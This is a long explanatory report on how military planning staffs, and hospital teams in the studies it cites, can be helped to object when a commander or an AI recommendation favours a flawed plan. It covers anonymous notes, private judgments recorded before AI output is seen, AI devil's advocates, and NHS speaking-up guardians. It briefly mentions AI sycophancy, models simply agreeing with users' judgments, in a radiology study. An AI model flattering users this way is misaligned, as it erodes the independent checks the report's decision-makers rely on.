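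The residents also found ways to cope with failure. Those who had only reported the facts often felt they had done their duty and that responsibility now lay with the supervisor. When persuasion failed, some told themselves that half an hour's delay would probably have made no difference. Others looked for allies, and one said that in real life they would have fetched the charge nurse, who was not included in the simulation.

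A logistics major who knows that a column can't cross a bridge can easily tell the briefing only that the bridge was last rated some years ago. The statement is true and relevant, and the major can leave feeling that the commander now knows about the problem, even though nobody has said that the column can't cross. A dissent procedure that asks only whether staff raised relevant information would count this as a success. A better form asks the officer to state what will go wrong and what the officer wants changed. Anyone who uses planted errors in training should likewise record whether officers only mentioned the relevant fact or also opposed the plan.

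The residents doubted their own judgement as learners, feared that a bad impression would cost them a job, and did not want to discredit the supervisor in front of the patient. A more senior resident whom they knew played the supervisor, yet all eight described the hierarchy as a real obstacle. One said they did not challenge her because she was staff. The role alone seems to have made a challenge difficult, at least in a simulation, although eight volunteers at one centre cannot show how common this is. Garber and colleagues conclude that hospitals must train supervising physicians as well as teach residents to speak up.

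### The wider record of training

O'Donovan and McAuliffe found 14 interventions that aimed to improve psychological safety or speaking up in hospitals and other healthcare settings, with mixed results. Those with the most encouraging results taught more than a script. In one, Thomas and colleagues trained people in a range of team behaviours. In a simulated resuscitation afterwards, the trained group asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more than a control group.

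Another study bears on whether a duty to object can make objecting safe. Ginsburg and Bain worked in the emergency department of a hospital that had begun holding staff accountable for speaking up about unsafe or unprofessional behaviour. They added role play, debriefings, staff huddles and individual meetings. The department's teamwork score started level with that of the control, the intensive care unit, and ended significantly higher. If the hospital's rule covered both units, the difference came from the practice and meetings, and the duty alone had done less. But the score combined speaking up with other aspects of teamwork, and the study compared only two units.

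Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. After a course by Johnson and Kimsey, 78 per cent of participants believed they were better able to question those in authority, and 75 per cent said they were no longer afraid to ask questions. O'Connor and colleagues showed interns videos of senior doctors describing times when they had struggled to be assertive, then tested the interns with actors playing patients. The interns' speaking up had not significantly improved. A headquarters that evaluates a course by asking officers whether they feel more confident could easily conclude, wrongly, that the course worked.

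Incident counts are hard to interpret here too. Johnson and Kimsey reported a marked fall in near misses and serious events that needed investigation, while Shapiro and colleagues reported a rise over three years in concerns about colleagues' professional behaviour. Both presented the change as an improvement. Both may be right, since the counts measure different things, but either change could also reflect how readily people reported. The three-year count is one of the few results in the review that extend far beyond the training, and O'Donovan and McAuliffe call for longer studies and more objective measures.

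### Changing what the senior person does

The most direct test of how a leader's behaviour affects whether juniors speak up comes from surgery. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues taught 55 medical students the basic steps of a keyhole operation on a simulator, so that they could recognise a mistake. The students then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation, with 28 randomly assigned to a surgeon who encouraged them and 27 to one who discouraged them. The encouraged students were significantly more likely to speak up when the surgeon made a mistake.

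The researchers assigned the surgeon's behaviour at random, so the difference can be attributed to it. But they had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the study cannot show whether encouragement led students to speak up or discouragement kept them quiet. Commanders would need to actively invite dissent if encouragement made the difference, but only to stop being hostile if discouragement did. The students also faced the surgeon in a single simulated operation, whereas a major has to keep working for the same commander afterwards.

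A flatter hierarchy may not be enough to get juniors to speak up unless commanders also invite them to. Garber and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which anaesthesia residents struggled to challenge a supervisor's error in both steep and flat hierarchies. An informal commander who uses first names could therefore still have a silent staff.

Studies of real workplaces are consistent with the surgical trial. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed physicians, nurses and respiratory therapists in neonatal intensive care units. People in lower-status professions felt less psychologically safe, but the gap was smaller where the physician in charge invited and appreciated their contributions. Edmondson (2003) studied cardiac surgery teams learning a less invasive technique. The teams that learned well tended to have surgeons who explained why the change mattered and played down their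 own status so that others would speak. James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) found that employees of a restaurant chain spoke up more to managers they saw as open, apparently because openness made speaking feel safer. The relationship was strongest among the best performers. None of the three studies can prove that open leaders cause staff to speak up, because a leader may have become more open when staff already spoke up usefully.

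In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) report a randomised trial in a global healthcare company. Managers in two of the groups received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each team member (*Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, MIT Sloan Management Review). In one group, the emails asked managers to let employees use the meetings to say what was important to them and where they needed support. The researchers found that meetings about employees' psychological needs raised psychological safety, and they contrast these with meetings focused on tasks. The 2022 draft described over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, while the 2025 revision uses data on more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees.

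This is unusually strong evidence that managers can raise psychological safety without restructuring anything. An email is weak encouragement, and some managers probably ignored it, so the meetings may do more than the trial suggests. But the result concerns what employees believed, and Frazier and colleagues found a modest link between psychological safety and voice, so a small rise in the belief might produce few extra objections. Meeting each of twelve officers for half an hour a month would also take six hours of the commander's time, which is feasible in garrison but much less so once planning has started.

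*Exploring the Utility of Psychological Safety in the Armed Forces* (Swain, Conkey and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Coutifaris and Grant on leaders who openly discuss criticism they have received. Subordinates copied the behaviour, and it made them feel safer. In Coutifaris and Grant's field experiment, these leaders' teams were still psychologically safer a year later, whereas asking for feedback had no lasting effect. A commander who tells the staff that the division criticised the last plan, and why, may therefore do more for lasting psychological safety than one who ends each briefing by asking if there are any questions.

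### How people learn what a leader is like

Most officers in a cell will never have contradicted the commander themselves, so they judge whether it is safe by how the commander treats others. Chen, Pradarelli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 surgical trainees in nine US programmes for *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*. Trainees named public humiliation as a major barrier to psychological safety, and it had long-term effects. One trainee felt comfortable asking questions if the surgeon was helpful to the chief resident, the most senior trainee in the room, but said nothing if the surgeon was punitive towards the chief.

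In a headquarters, the executive officer and the operations officer are in the chief resident's position. A commander can be patient with majors and still silence them by berating the executive officer in front of them.

Being left alone did not help either. One trainee reported feeling less safe asking questions because surgeons rarely asked any, which left few chances to give a wrong answer and find that nothing bad happened. By the same reasoning, a commander who never calls on the major, perhaps out of courtesy, deprives the major of low-stakes evidence about q. Asking officers routine questions about fuel and roads, and reacting calmly to wrong answers, may make it easier for them to bring up the bridge later.

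A leader can also build opportunities to speak up into the work. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* evaluated a structured briefing that teams held during operations. Surgical staff rated how easy it felt to speak up, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the briefings were introduced. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia providers and circulating nurses gave significantly higher ratings afterwards. Residents gave high ratings throughout.

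Average ratings were between 5.8 and 6.3, so people already thought speaking up was easy. In the Boston simulation, only a quarter of experienced anaesthetists challenged a colleague. The two studies involved different people and settings, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that people who give high ratings will speak up. Anaesthesia providers and circulating nurses also found speaking up harder during more difficult operations, when a warning is likely to matter most. A headquarters that surveys its staff after an easy exercise may overestimate how readily they will speak up during a hard one.

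### What armed forces have studied

Research on psychological safety in armed forces seldom examines what happens when an officer opposes a plan. The setting closest to the invented cell is in Hedlund and Österberg's 2013 study of team training, leadership and psychological safety during a Swedish military staff exercise. That study examined how teams learn, which is broader than dissent. Later work has moved further from planning. Lobato and colleagues (2023) studied leadership in the Spanish Air Force as a way to reduce stress at work. The British Ministry of Defence's study of major projects, which also found that leaders' behaviour mattered most, concerned procurement and similar programmes.

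Swain and colleagues at West Point reviewed the literature and concluded that psychological safety suits armed forces, partly because surgical teams share the military's steep hierarchy and life-or-death stakes. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual on developing leaders already instructs them to review climate survey results and ask whether members feel "psychologically safe and protected".

The review's advice is mostly about how commanders should behave. They should be competent, admit their weaknesses, accept honest failure without celebrating it, discuss mistakes in after-action reviews, and withhold their opinions when appropriate, because subordinates tend to hear a senior officer's suggestion as an instruction. Swain and colleagues drew these steps largely from civilian studies and did not test them in units. They also warn that leaders may only make a show of being open. They cite an estimate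 that about 26 per cent of leaders develop the skills to create psychological safety, and research suggesting that inconsistent humility can undermine the effect.

That is a reason not to rely on the commander alone. Commanders change posts every few years, and a headquarters cannot guarantee that its next one will be among the 26 per cent, but a procedure stays in place when a commander leaves.

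*Building Psychological Safety among Teams during Defense Support of Civil Activities* (Biggs, 2025) discusses disaster response, where people who have never met must work together at once and have no time to build trust. Biggs, a US Navy research psychologist, suggests relying on procedures adapted from the way ships plan their training. The most junior person who assembled a piece of information stands up and briefs it, while the training officer only coordinates. People brief only matters they are responsible for, and when someone reports a deficiency, the team asks what help that person needs instead of taking over the problem.

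A planning cell assembled that week has much the same difficulty. Under Biggs's scheme, the logistics major would brief the crossing and could report a problem with the bridge without interrupting someone else's briefing. The proposal rests on naval practice and research on civilian teams, and Biggs reports no trial of it. It could also backfire, because a junior officer who has to brief a harsh commander can't avoid the commander's reaction. There appears to be no published trial in which a military headquarters changed its commander's behaviour, or trained its staff to object, and then counted how many officers opposed a faulty plan.

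### The objection from unity of command

Armed forces put one person in charge so that everyone acts on the same plan. Open disagreement could weaken this if officers carry out a plan half-heartedly after arguing against it in public, or keep arguing while subordinate units wait for orders. Swain and colleagues, who favour psychological safety, write that a culture of speaking up could create the false impression that staff can debate decisions, and so damage good order and discipline.

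There is evidence that hierarchy is useful. Swain and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Himalayan mountaineering expeditions by Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, which found that climbers from countries with more hierarchical cultures were more likely to reach the summit and also more likely to die on the way. This is a correlation across countries, but it fits a plausible account of command, in which a strict hierarchy helps a group coordinate but makes its members less likely to warn the leader of danger.

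The usual reply is that advice ends when the commander decides. Until then the major may argue against plan B as strongly as the facts require, and afterwards the major carries out the decision. On this view, dissent gives the commander better information without weakening the commander's authority to decide. The two-challenge rule offers some support for this view, since aviation developed it within a strict hierarchy and limited it to unsafe actions.

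The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on everyone knowing when the commander has decided, which is often unclear in planning. Staff may treat a known preference as a decision days before any approval, and so stop giving advice before the analysis begins. An AI recommendation can make this happen even earlier. Once the system has ranked B first and the commander has nodded, the cell may start writing the order, and an objection then looks like disobedience even though nobody has approved anything.

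A headquarters can name the step at which the commander decides, usually the approval of a course of action, and state that guidance and AI rankings issued before that step are open to challenge. It also needs an exception for new facts. If an engineer reports two hours after the decision that the bridge cannot carry the column, staff must be able to tell the commander at once. A workable rule is that after the decision staff may report facts the commander did not have, but may not reargue a judgement the commander has already heard and rejected.

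No study settles how much psychological safety affects discipline. Swain and colleagues leave the question for future research and suggest comparing disciplinary infractions across organisations. Until someone does, the objection about discipline is a reason to define when dissent ends, but a weak reason to allow less dissent before then.

### Too much safety in routine work

Very high psychological safety can harm performance. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), whose work Swain and colleagues summarise, found a curved relationship between psychological safety and team performance. Among people doing routine tasks, performance fell as psychological safety reached higher levels. Performance in organisations with very high psychological safety may suffer if people don't feel accountable for their work. Swain and colleagues also cite Deng and colleagues, who found that psychological safety sometimes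 reduced the motivation to work, and Langfred, who found that members of self-managing teams with high trust monitored each other less and that these teams could perform worse.

These findings concern routine work, not a staff debating three ways across a river. But much of the work of catching an AI system's errors is routine. Someone has to compare unit designations, check when an engineer last rated a bridge, and repeatedly recalculate march times. In a psychologically safe cell, everyone may assume that a trusted colleague has done these checks. An outdated bridge rating could then go unreported because nobody looked at it, even though any of the officers would have been willing to tell the commander.

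A headquarters can keep the two demands separate by holding a named officer responsible for each check, with consequences for skipping it, while penalizing nobody for reporting what a check finds. The study does not show how much psychological safety would be harmful in a planning staff, but a cell with a feared commander probably has far less than that.

### Before and after an AI recommendation is briefed

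The table lists steps a commander can take around a briefing and how far researchers have tested each one. None of the tests involved a recommendation from an AI system.

| Step | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meet each officer individually about what they need | Weeks before | Randomised trial in a company raised psychological safety (Castro and colleagues) |
| Teach the cell a script for objecting | Weeks before | Training only the speakers made no significant difference in one randomised trial (Raemer and colleagues) |
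| Keep quiet about the preferred option | Before | Advice from Swain and colleagues, who did not test it |
| Invite objections openly | At the briefing | More students spoke up in a randomised simulation (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues) |
| Have the officer who checked an input brief it | At the briefing | Naval practice, no trial (Biggs) |
| Acknowledge every objection | At the briefing | Part of the two-challenge rule, with no separate test (AHRQ) |
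| Avoid early judgements when reviewing what happened | Afterwards | Association in simulated anaesthesia teams (O'Donovan and McAuliffe) |
| Tell staff about criticism of one's own decisions | Afterwards | Field experiment found an effect a year later (Coutifaris and Grant) |

Dufresne studied anaesthesia teams as they reviewed a simulated emergency. Teams felt less safe when the person leading the discussion made negative judgements, and also when the leader mixed their own views with questions during the first ten minutes. The second finding conflicts with what trainers often recommend. The lesson for commanders is to let the staff talk first in an after-action review, even when the commander has a clear idea of what went wrong.

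The oldest advice to commanders, to hide their preferred option, will often fail. In the invented cell, all twelve officers know that the commander favours B, so silence now would look like a test. An AI system adds a second problem because its ranking shows the staff an answer even if the commander has said nothing. The staff could brief the facts and each section's doubts before showing the ranking. Where the staff already know the commander's preference, the commander can admit it and ask each section chief for the one assumption that would make plan B fail if it were wrong.

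Unlike a general invitation, this question gives the logistics major a reason to mention the bridge without volunteering to oppose anyone. It also asks for a consequence, so a date alone is not enough, and it directs attention to the system's inputs, which officers can check. Staff will still watch what happens to the first person who answers honestly. If the commander replies that the system has surely taken the bridge into account, the other eleven will conclude that the question was not meant seriously.

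## Objecting anonymously or through an AI system

Officers who fear the consequences of objecting may stay silent even when a commander asks for objections, so a headquarters can try to hide who objected. Staff can leave unsigned notes, or every officer can record a private judgment before seeing what the AI system recommends. An AI system can also raise counterarguments, or restate a junior officer's private objection as its own. These methods aim to lower the chance of a penalty. They don't give the commander a reason to act on an objection, so they do little for an officer who stays silent because they think objecting is futile.

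### How many officers could have written the note

In the invented planning cell, any of twelve people could have written an unsigned note, so a commander guessing at random would be right about 8 per cent of the time. But suppose the note explains that the bridge cannot carry the column, and only the logistics major and an engineer know about bridges. One of them probably wrote it, and a guess between the two would be right about half the time. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* notes the same weakness in small groups, where an unusual opinion can reveal who holds it.

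In the cost model, a signed objection currently has an expected gain of 2 for the major and an expected loss of 6. If a commander who wants to punish the author of an unsigned note picks one plausible author at random, the major's expected loss is 6 divided by the number of plausible authors. The last column assumes that the commander is half as likely to act on an unsigned note as on a signed one.

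| Plausible authors | Expected loss | If p stays at 0.2 (gain 2) | If p falls to 0.1 (gain 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | stays silent | stays silent |
| 4 | 1.5 | writes the note | stays silent |
| 12 | 0.5 | writes the note | writes the note |

The major needs more than three people who could plausibly have written the objection, or more than six if anonymity halves p. There are usually fewer such people than one would expect from the headcount, because a commander also remembers who has argued before and may recognise someone's writing style.

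Anonymity also moves part of the penalty onto other people. With two plausible authors, the engineer has the same expected loss of 3 as the major, despite writing nothing. If the commander marks down both officers, the major loses as much as with a signed note, and the engineer is penalized too. A considerate major might therefore stay silent to protect the engineer.

A headquarters can make anonymous objections harder to trace by increasing the number of people who could plausibly have written them. If the AI system's output lists each input with its date, all twelve officers can see that the bridge rating is old, and any of them could have written a note asking about it. A note that included a calculation of axle loads would still suggest that one of the two specialists wrote it. The vaguer note is safer for its author, but a commander can easily overlook it.

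### What an unsigned note loses

If a staff member objects in an unsigned note, the commander cannot ask them follow-up questions, such as what load a bridge will bear or where the figure came from. The staff member could answer on a shared page without signing, but each answer gives another clue to their identity. Instead, a named person outside the chain of command could pass questions and answers between them.

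An unsigned note is also harder to believe. Suppose that warnings about bridges are right 80 per cent of the time when they come from the two specialists and 20 per cent of the time when they come from the other ten officers. If all twelve are equally likely to have written the note, it has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The commander can be 80 per cent confident in it only by working out that a specialist wrote it, which defeats the purpose of leaving it unsigned. The author can avoid this problem by suggesting a check that somebody else can make, such as calling the division's engineers for the bridge's current rating, because the result doesn't depend on who suggested the call.

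If an anonymous note turns out to be right, its author gets no credit and so doesn't build the record of useful help that made challengers less threatening to leaders in Smith and colleagues' research. Anonymity can also protect people who write malicious notes, and a senior officer could use it to fake support for the preferred option.

These losses matter less if the objector would otherwise stay silent. A commander can still spend ten minutes checking a warning that has a 30 per cent chance of being right. But the commander also learns from the note that somebody on the staff disagrees, and a punitive commander may start looking for the author.

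### Private judgments before the AI output appears

If every officer must write down a view at the same time, writing one does not single anyone out as a dissenter. Most research on this method has tested whether it makes judgments more accurate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people in Spain judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the first, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to see an AI system's assessment before judging and 74 to judge before seeing it. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

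Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. People who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better and followed it less, although neither group avoided automation bias completely. The participants in the Spanish study were members of the public judging alone online, so the study is evidence about the effect of seeing advice before or after judging, but not about speaking to a superior.

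Whether people form their own judgement before or after consulting an AI system may matter much less when its advice is good. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found that clinicians scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases when they consulted the AI first and 82 per cent when they consulted it after forming their own opinion, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Judging first therefore seems to sacrifice little accuracy, and it probably helps mainly when the system is wrong. It is worthwhile because wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly after a wrong AI suggestion.

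Judging first can create a different bias. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians tended to stick to the possible diagnoses they had listed without help. An officer who has written "plan B" on a form may likewise defend B when new facts arrive. Asking officers what could make each plan fail carries less of this risk because it does not commit them to a choice.

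What the form asks also matters, because private judgments can be independent of the AI system but still influenced by the commander, whose preference the whole cell knows. If the form asks which plan is best, ten officers may write B and two may write C, and the commander will see a large majority for B. If it asks for the fact most likely to make each plan fail, one or two officers may mention the bridge. Whoever collects the forms should pass on every such fact without names and leave out the tally.

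Officers should also record how sure they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 answers to reasoning puzzles on which a person and an AI system had disagreed. People who had given their own answer the lowest of five confidence ratings switched to the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those who had given the highest. The researchers decided on this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers only 27 people. Still, it suggests that unsure officers are the most likely to drop their doubts once they see the recommendation, and those doubts may be lost unless a form has already recorded them.

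The AI system should also work without seeing the staff's judgments, because it may simply agree with them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a study of models answering questions about the mouth and jaw, suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgments separately before either sees the other's, but does not test this.

The best time to collect the forms in a planning cycle is after the wargame, when officers know the plans, and before the system ranks them. If the system also wrote the plans, officers can record their doubts about its main inputs before they see its output. Ten minutes is probably enough. The forms hide the major's identity no better than an unsigned note would, because a remark about the bridge points to the same two people. But they give the major an excuse to raise the problem, since the headquarters asked. If the major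 writes about the bridge on the form and then says nothing at the briefing, the form is also evidence that the major held back a doubt.

### An experiment with three seniors and one junior

Some groups appoint a member as devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are arguing, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). They may also become unpopular with powerful members. An AI system could take the role because it has no career to protect.

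Soohwan Lee and colleagues tested this with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups of four, in the same study that described how opinions identify people in small groups. They randomly assigned three people in each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. Seniors could award extra pay, and juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, though everyone received the same amount in the end. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe choice and juniors towards a bold one.

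Each group held two 20-minute discussions by text, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire. One discussion was a baseline without AI. In the other, half the groups had a system that posted a gentle question challenging the majority's view after every eight messages. The remaining groups had the same system plus a private channel through which the junior could send an objection for the system to reword and post as its own. Seniors did not know about the channel, and the system kept posting its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell which messages had come from the junior.

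The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Restated objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

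Counterarguments from the AI system made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised, and some juniors said the discussion felt more open. But juniors did not feel safer, as their comfort in expressing opinions hardly changed. Restated objections lowered that comfort considerably. The statistical model estimates a drop of 1.40 points from the baseline. This is larger than the difference of about 1.1 between the raw averages because the model allows for differences between people and gives extreme answers less weight. Seniors' comfort hardly varied between conditions.

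Lee and colleagues report that the private channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed about 23 per cent more characters than in the baseline discussions, but they did not send more messages, and the difference in typing was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The group's final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that helping juniors take part may not be enough to change decisions in a hierarchy.

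### Why restating the objection backfired

Later interviews help explain the result. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors could ignore a question the system had generated without harming anyone, but when they ignored a junior's objection that it had restated, the junior recognised it as their own. One junior had expected the AI to win the opinion more recognition and felt a little intimidated when it did not.

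Juniors also described practical problems. They had to wait for the system's next turn before their point appeared, and by then the discussion might have moved on. One found the AI's rewording too formal. Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's message changed the decision. Seniors noticed that the system's position shifted as the group's consensus did, and some came to think it disagreed for the sake of disagreeing.

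The camouflage probably contributed to the problem. Group members sent about 15 messages each, so a system that posted after every eight messages would have posted about seven times in a discussion. A junior who used the channel once would have supplied one of those posts. The other six made the junior harder to identify, but they also got seniors used to ignoring the system. A commander who has learned that most of a tool's questions are routine may treat a question about the bridge as routine too.

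An AI system would also be less able to hide who raised an objection in a headquarters. The experiment depended on seniors not knowing about the private channel, but a commander would normally know what the staff's software does. If the system asked about the bridge's load, the commander would again suspect the major and the engineer. The experimental system also stored juniors' private messages in a database, and officers would reasonably ask who could read them.

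The experiment is a limited guide to military staffs. Only 12 juniors used each version of the system, and the researchers measured psychological safety with a single question. The participants were strangers acting out assigned roles, and the juniors risked only a small payment. The juniors argued for a preference that the instructions had given them, whereas the major has a fact that an engineer can check. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether either system improved decisions.

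The low stakes probably matter most. Anonymity is meant to protect people from punishment, and these juniors had little punishment to fear, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of hiding the speaker much better than the benefits. Lee and colleagues accept that restating could still be useful where open dissent brings severe punishment, but did not test it there. An earlier paper by the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), reports that an AI devil's advocate made a junior feel less isolated and had only a subtle effect on decisions. Some of its quotations are almost identical to those in the 2026 paper, so the two may share participants and should not count as independent results.

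### When an AI system contradicts the team

A more argumentative AI system can make people feel less safe. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into online teams of three for a ten-minute text discussion. The tasks were a survival exercise, an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car, and inventing a film plot. Some teams were all human, and others included one or two AI members instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. The researchers did not tell participants that some teammates might be AI, and participants correctly identified only about 31 per cent of the AI members.

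The researchers measured psychological safety with Edmondson's seven questions. Independent raters, who did not know which teams included AI, scored the quality of the discussion. The table shows how teams with contrarian AI members differed from all-human teams, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores typically spread.

| Team | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
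| Two people and one contrarian AI | −0.671 | −0.856 |
| One person and two contrarian AIs | −0.881 | No significant difference |

If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.671 in psychological safety means the average person in a team with one contrarian AI felt less safe than about 75 per cent of people in all-human teams. A supportive AI in a team with two people improved discussion quality by 0.590 and did not significantly change psychological safety.

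The contrarian AI did have a benefit. Participants worked on their task alone before and after the discussion. In the survival exercise, which has an expert solution, people who had discussed it with one contrarian AI improved more than people from all-human teams. Finding an unsafe bridge is more like this exercise than like writing a film plot. But people who had worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those from all-human teams, so the gain may have come from extra suggestions rather than contradiction.

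The AI counterarguments in Lee and colleagues' experiment did not have this effect on safety, perhaps because the two experiments designed their AIs differently. Each contrarian AI in Yan and colleagues' experiment checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, which comes to roughly twelve messages in ten minutes. Lee and colleagues' system was labelled as AI and posted about seven messages in twenty minutes, phrased as gentle questions. The contrarian AIs also used more negative and moralising language than people did, and participants who mistook them for people may have felt attacked by a colleague. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, but a headquarters can easily adopt all the gentler features.

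*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared AI systems that recommended an answer, analysed the options or acted as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate consistently reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice but made them more likely to reject correct advice. A staff that uses one can therefore expect to spend time defending sound plans.

### When each option is worth choosing

Anonymity can substitute for a safe climate only when many people could have raised the objection and someone else can check it. In the invented cell, someone else can check the bridge, but only two officers are likely to have raised an objection about it.

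Private judgments are the best default. They take a few minutes, help officers form a view before the AI system influences it, and do not require the headquarters to keep a secret. They work best with a commander who is impatient but not vindictive, because the commander can easily guess who wrote them. The evidence for them comes from people working alone, so it is unproven whether they help staff speak up in a headquarters.

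Unsigned notes suit a large headquarters and problems that many people see, such as a planning tool that keeps inventing unit designations or a commander who humiliates briefers. In a small cell, they are a last resort for a specialist who would otherwise say nothing. An unsigned note should give a fact and a way to check it, and leave out details that only one person would know.

AI counterarguments are worth using when a staff agrees too quickly and its members are not especially frightened. The 101st Airborne brigade did something similar when its executive officer took AI-generated questions into a staff meeting. A few questions before the decision are enough, and a section chief should have to answer each one, because Lee and colleagues found that ignored counterarguments left juniors feeling there was less room for their concerns. The questions will not reliably catch the bridge rating.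 If a plan rests on 30 assumptions and the system questions seven at random, it has a 23 per cent chance of picking that one, whereas a dated list of inputs would always show it.

Objections restated by an AI system are the hardest to justify. A headquarters might consider them when open dissent brings severe punishment and staff trust nobody to carry a message for them. Officers should be able to approve the wording and choose when the objection appears, as Lee and colleagues suggest, and they should know who can read the log. If that person reports to the commander, an officer with reason to fear reprisal should not use the system.

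## Appointing someone outside the chain of command to receive objections

An officer who is afraid to object at a briefing, and whose unsigned note would be easy to trace, could instead tell a named person whose job is to take objections forward. That person can ask follow-up questions and keep the officer's name private as far as the facts allow. England's National Health Service has the most experience with this safeguard. Its Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, now more than 1,500 people, received almost 38,000 cases in the year to March 2026. But many NHS staff who feel safe raising a concern still doubt that anybody will act on it.

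### Why English hospitals appointed guardians

The guardians have their origin in the appalling care that patients received at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust between 2005 and 2009. (An NHS trust is a public body that runs hospitals or community services.) *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) describes how a public inquiry under the barrister Robert Francis found that the trust often ignored staff who raised concerns, and that colleagues mistreated them. Francis mainly blamed the trust's board, which had not listened enough to patients and staff.

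The government then commissioned Francis to review how the whole service treated people who spoke up. His Freedom to Speak Up review, published in 2015, found widespread reluctance to speak up among some workers, who felt it would achieve nothing, and described harm to some who had done so. He proposed a guardian in every trust, so that nobody would suffer for raising a concern and speaking up would become routine. Trusts began appointing guardians in October 2016 and had to pay for them from their own budgets. Francis left most of the details to the trusts' boards.

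### What a guardian does and whom a guardian answers to

A typical case goes through five steps:

1. A worker contacts the guardian, often because the usual channels have failed or feel unsafe.
2. The guardian listens, thanks the worker and explains the options.
3. The guardian takes the concern to someone who can act on it, if necessary a senior manager or the board.
4. The guardian presses for a timely response and makes sure the worker hears the outcome.
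5. The guardian records the case, asks whether the worker would speak up again, and reports figures without names every quarter.

Guardians also look for patterns across cases and try to remove whatever discourages staff from speaking up. They work within the trust's existing procedures, so they can bring a concern to a manager but cannot overrule the manager's decision.

Francis wanted the chief executive to appoint the guardian, who would then act independently. But the trust employs the guardian, and its board is responsible for the speaking-up culture. Jones and colleagues note that the official guidance calls for guardians to think independently and be independent of the hierarchy, but sets out no separate procedures for them. They consider guardians potentially vulnerable, because guardians have to hold their own employer to account. Until 2026 a small National Guardian's Office trained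 and advised guardians and published their figures, but did not employ them.

### The numbers since 2017

About 200 guardians worked in NHS trusts in 2017. The whole network had passed 1,000 by July 2023, according to *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up* (National Guardian's Office, 2023). The office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) counted 1,519 in March 2026, of whom 417 worked in trusts. The others worked in places such as hospices, family doctors' practices and private healthcare companies. Trust guardians received 89 per cent of the cases in 2025/26, about 81 each, compared with about four each for guardians elsewhere.

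The table draws on the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). "Worse off" means the person reported some detriment for speaking up.

| Year to March | Cases | Anonymous | Worse off for speaking | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 5.1% | – |
| 2019 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 4.6% | – |
| 2020 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
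| 2022 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2024 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2025 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2026 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

The number of cases has risen more than fivefold, but Jones and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell what a rise or fall means. A high count is not necessarily a bad sign, as with drug errors on hospital wards, and the count depends partly on how much time the guardian has to receive cases.

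The share of people who stay anonymous is more informative. In every year since 2018/19, almost nine in ten people have told the guardian who they were. This suggests that many staff who want protection from their managers will still give their name to someone they trust, although people who trusted nobody presumably stayed away. The anonymous share has risen by three percentage points since 2022/23.

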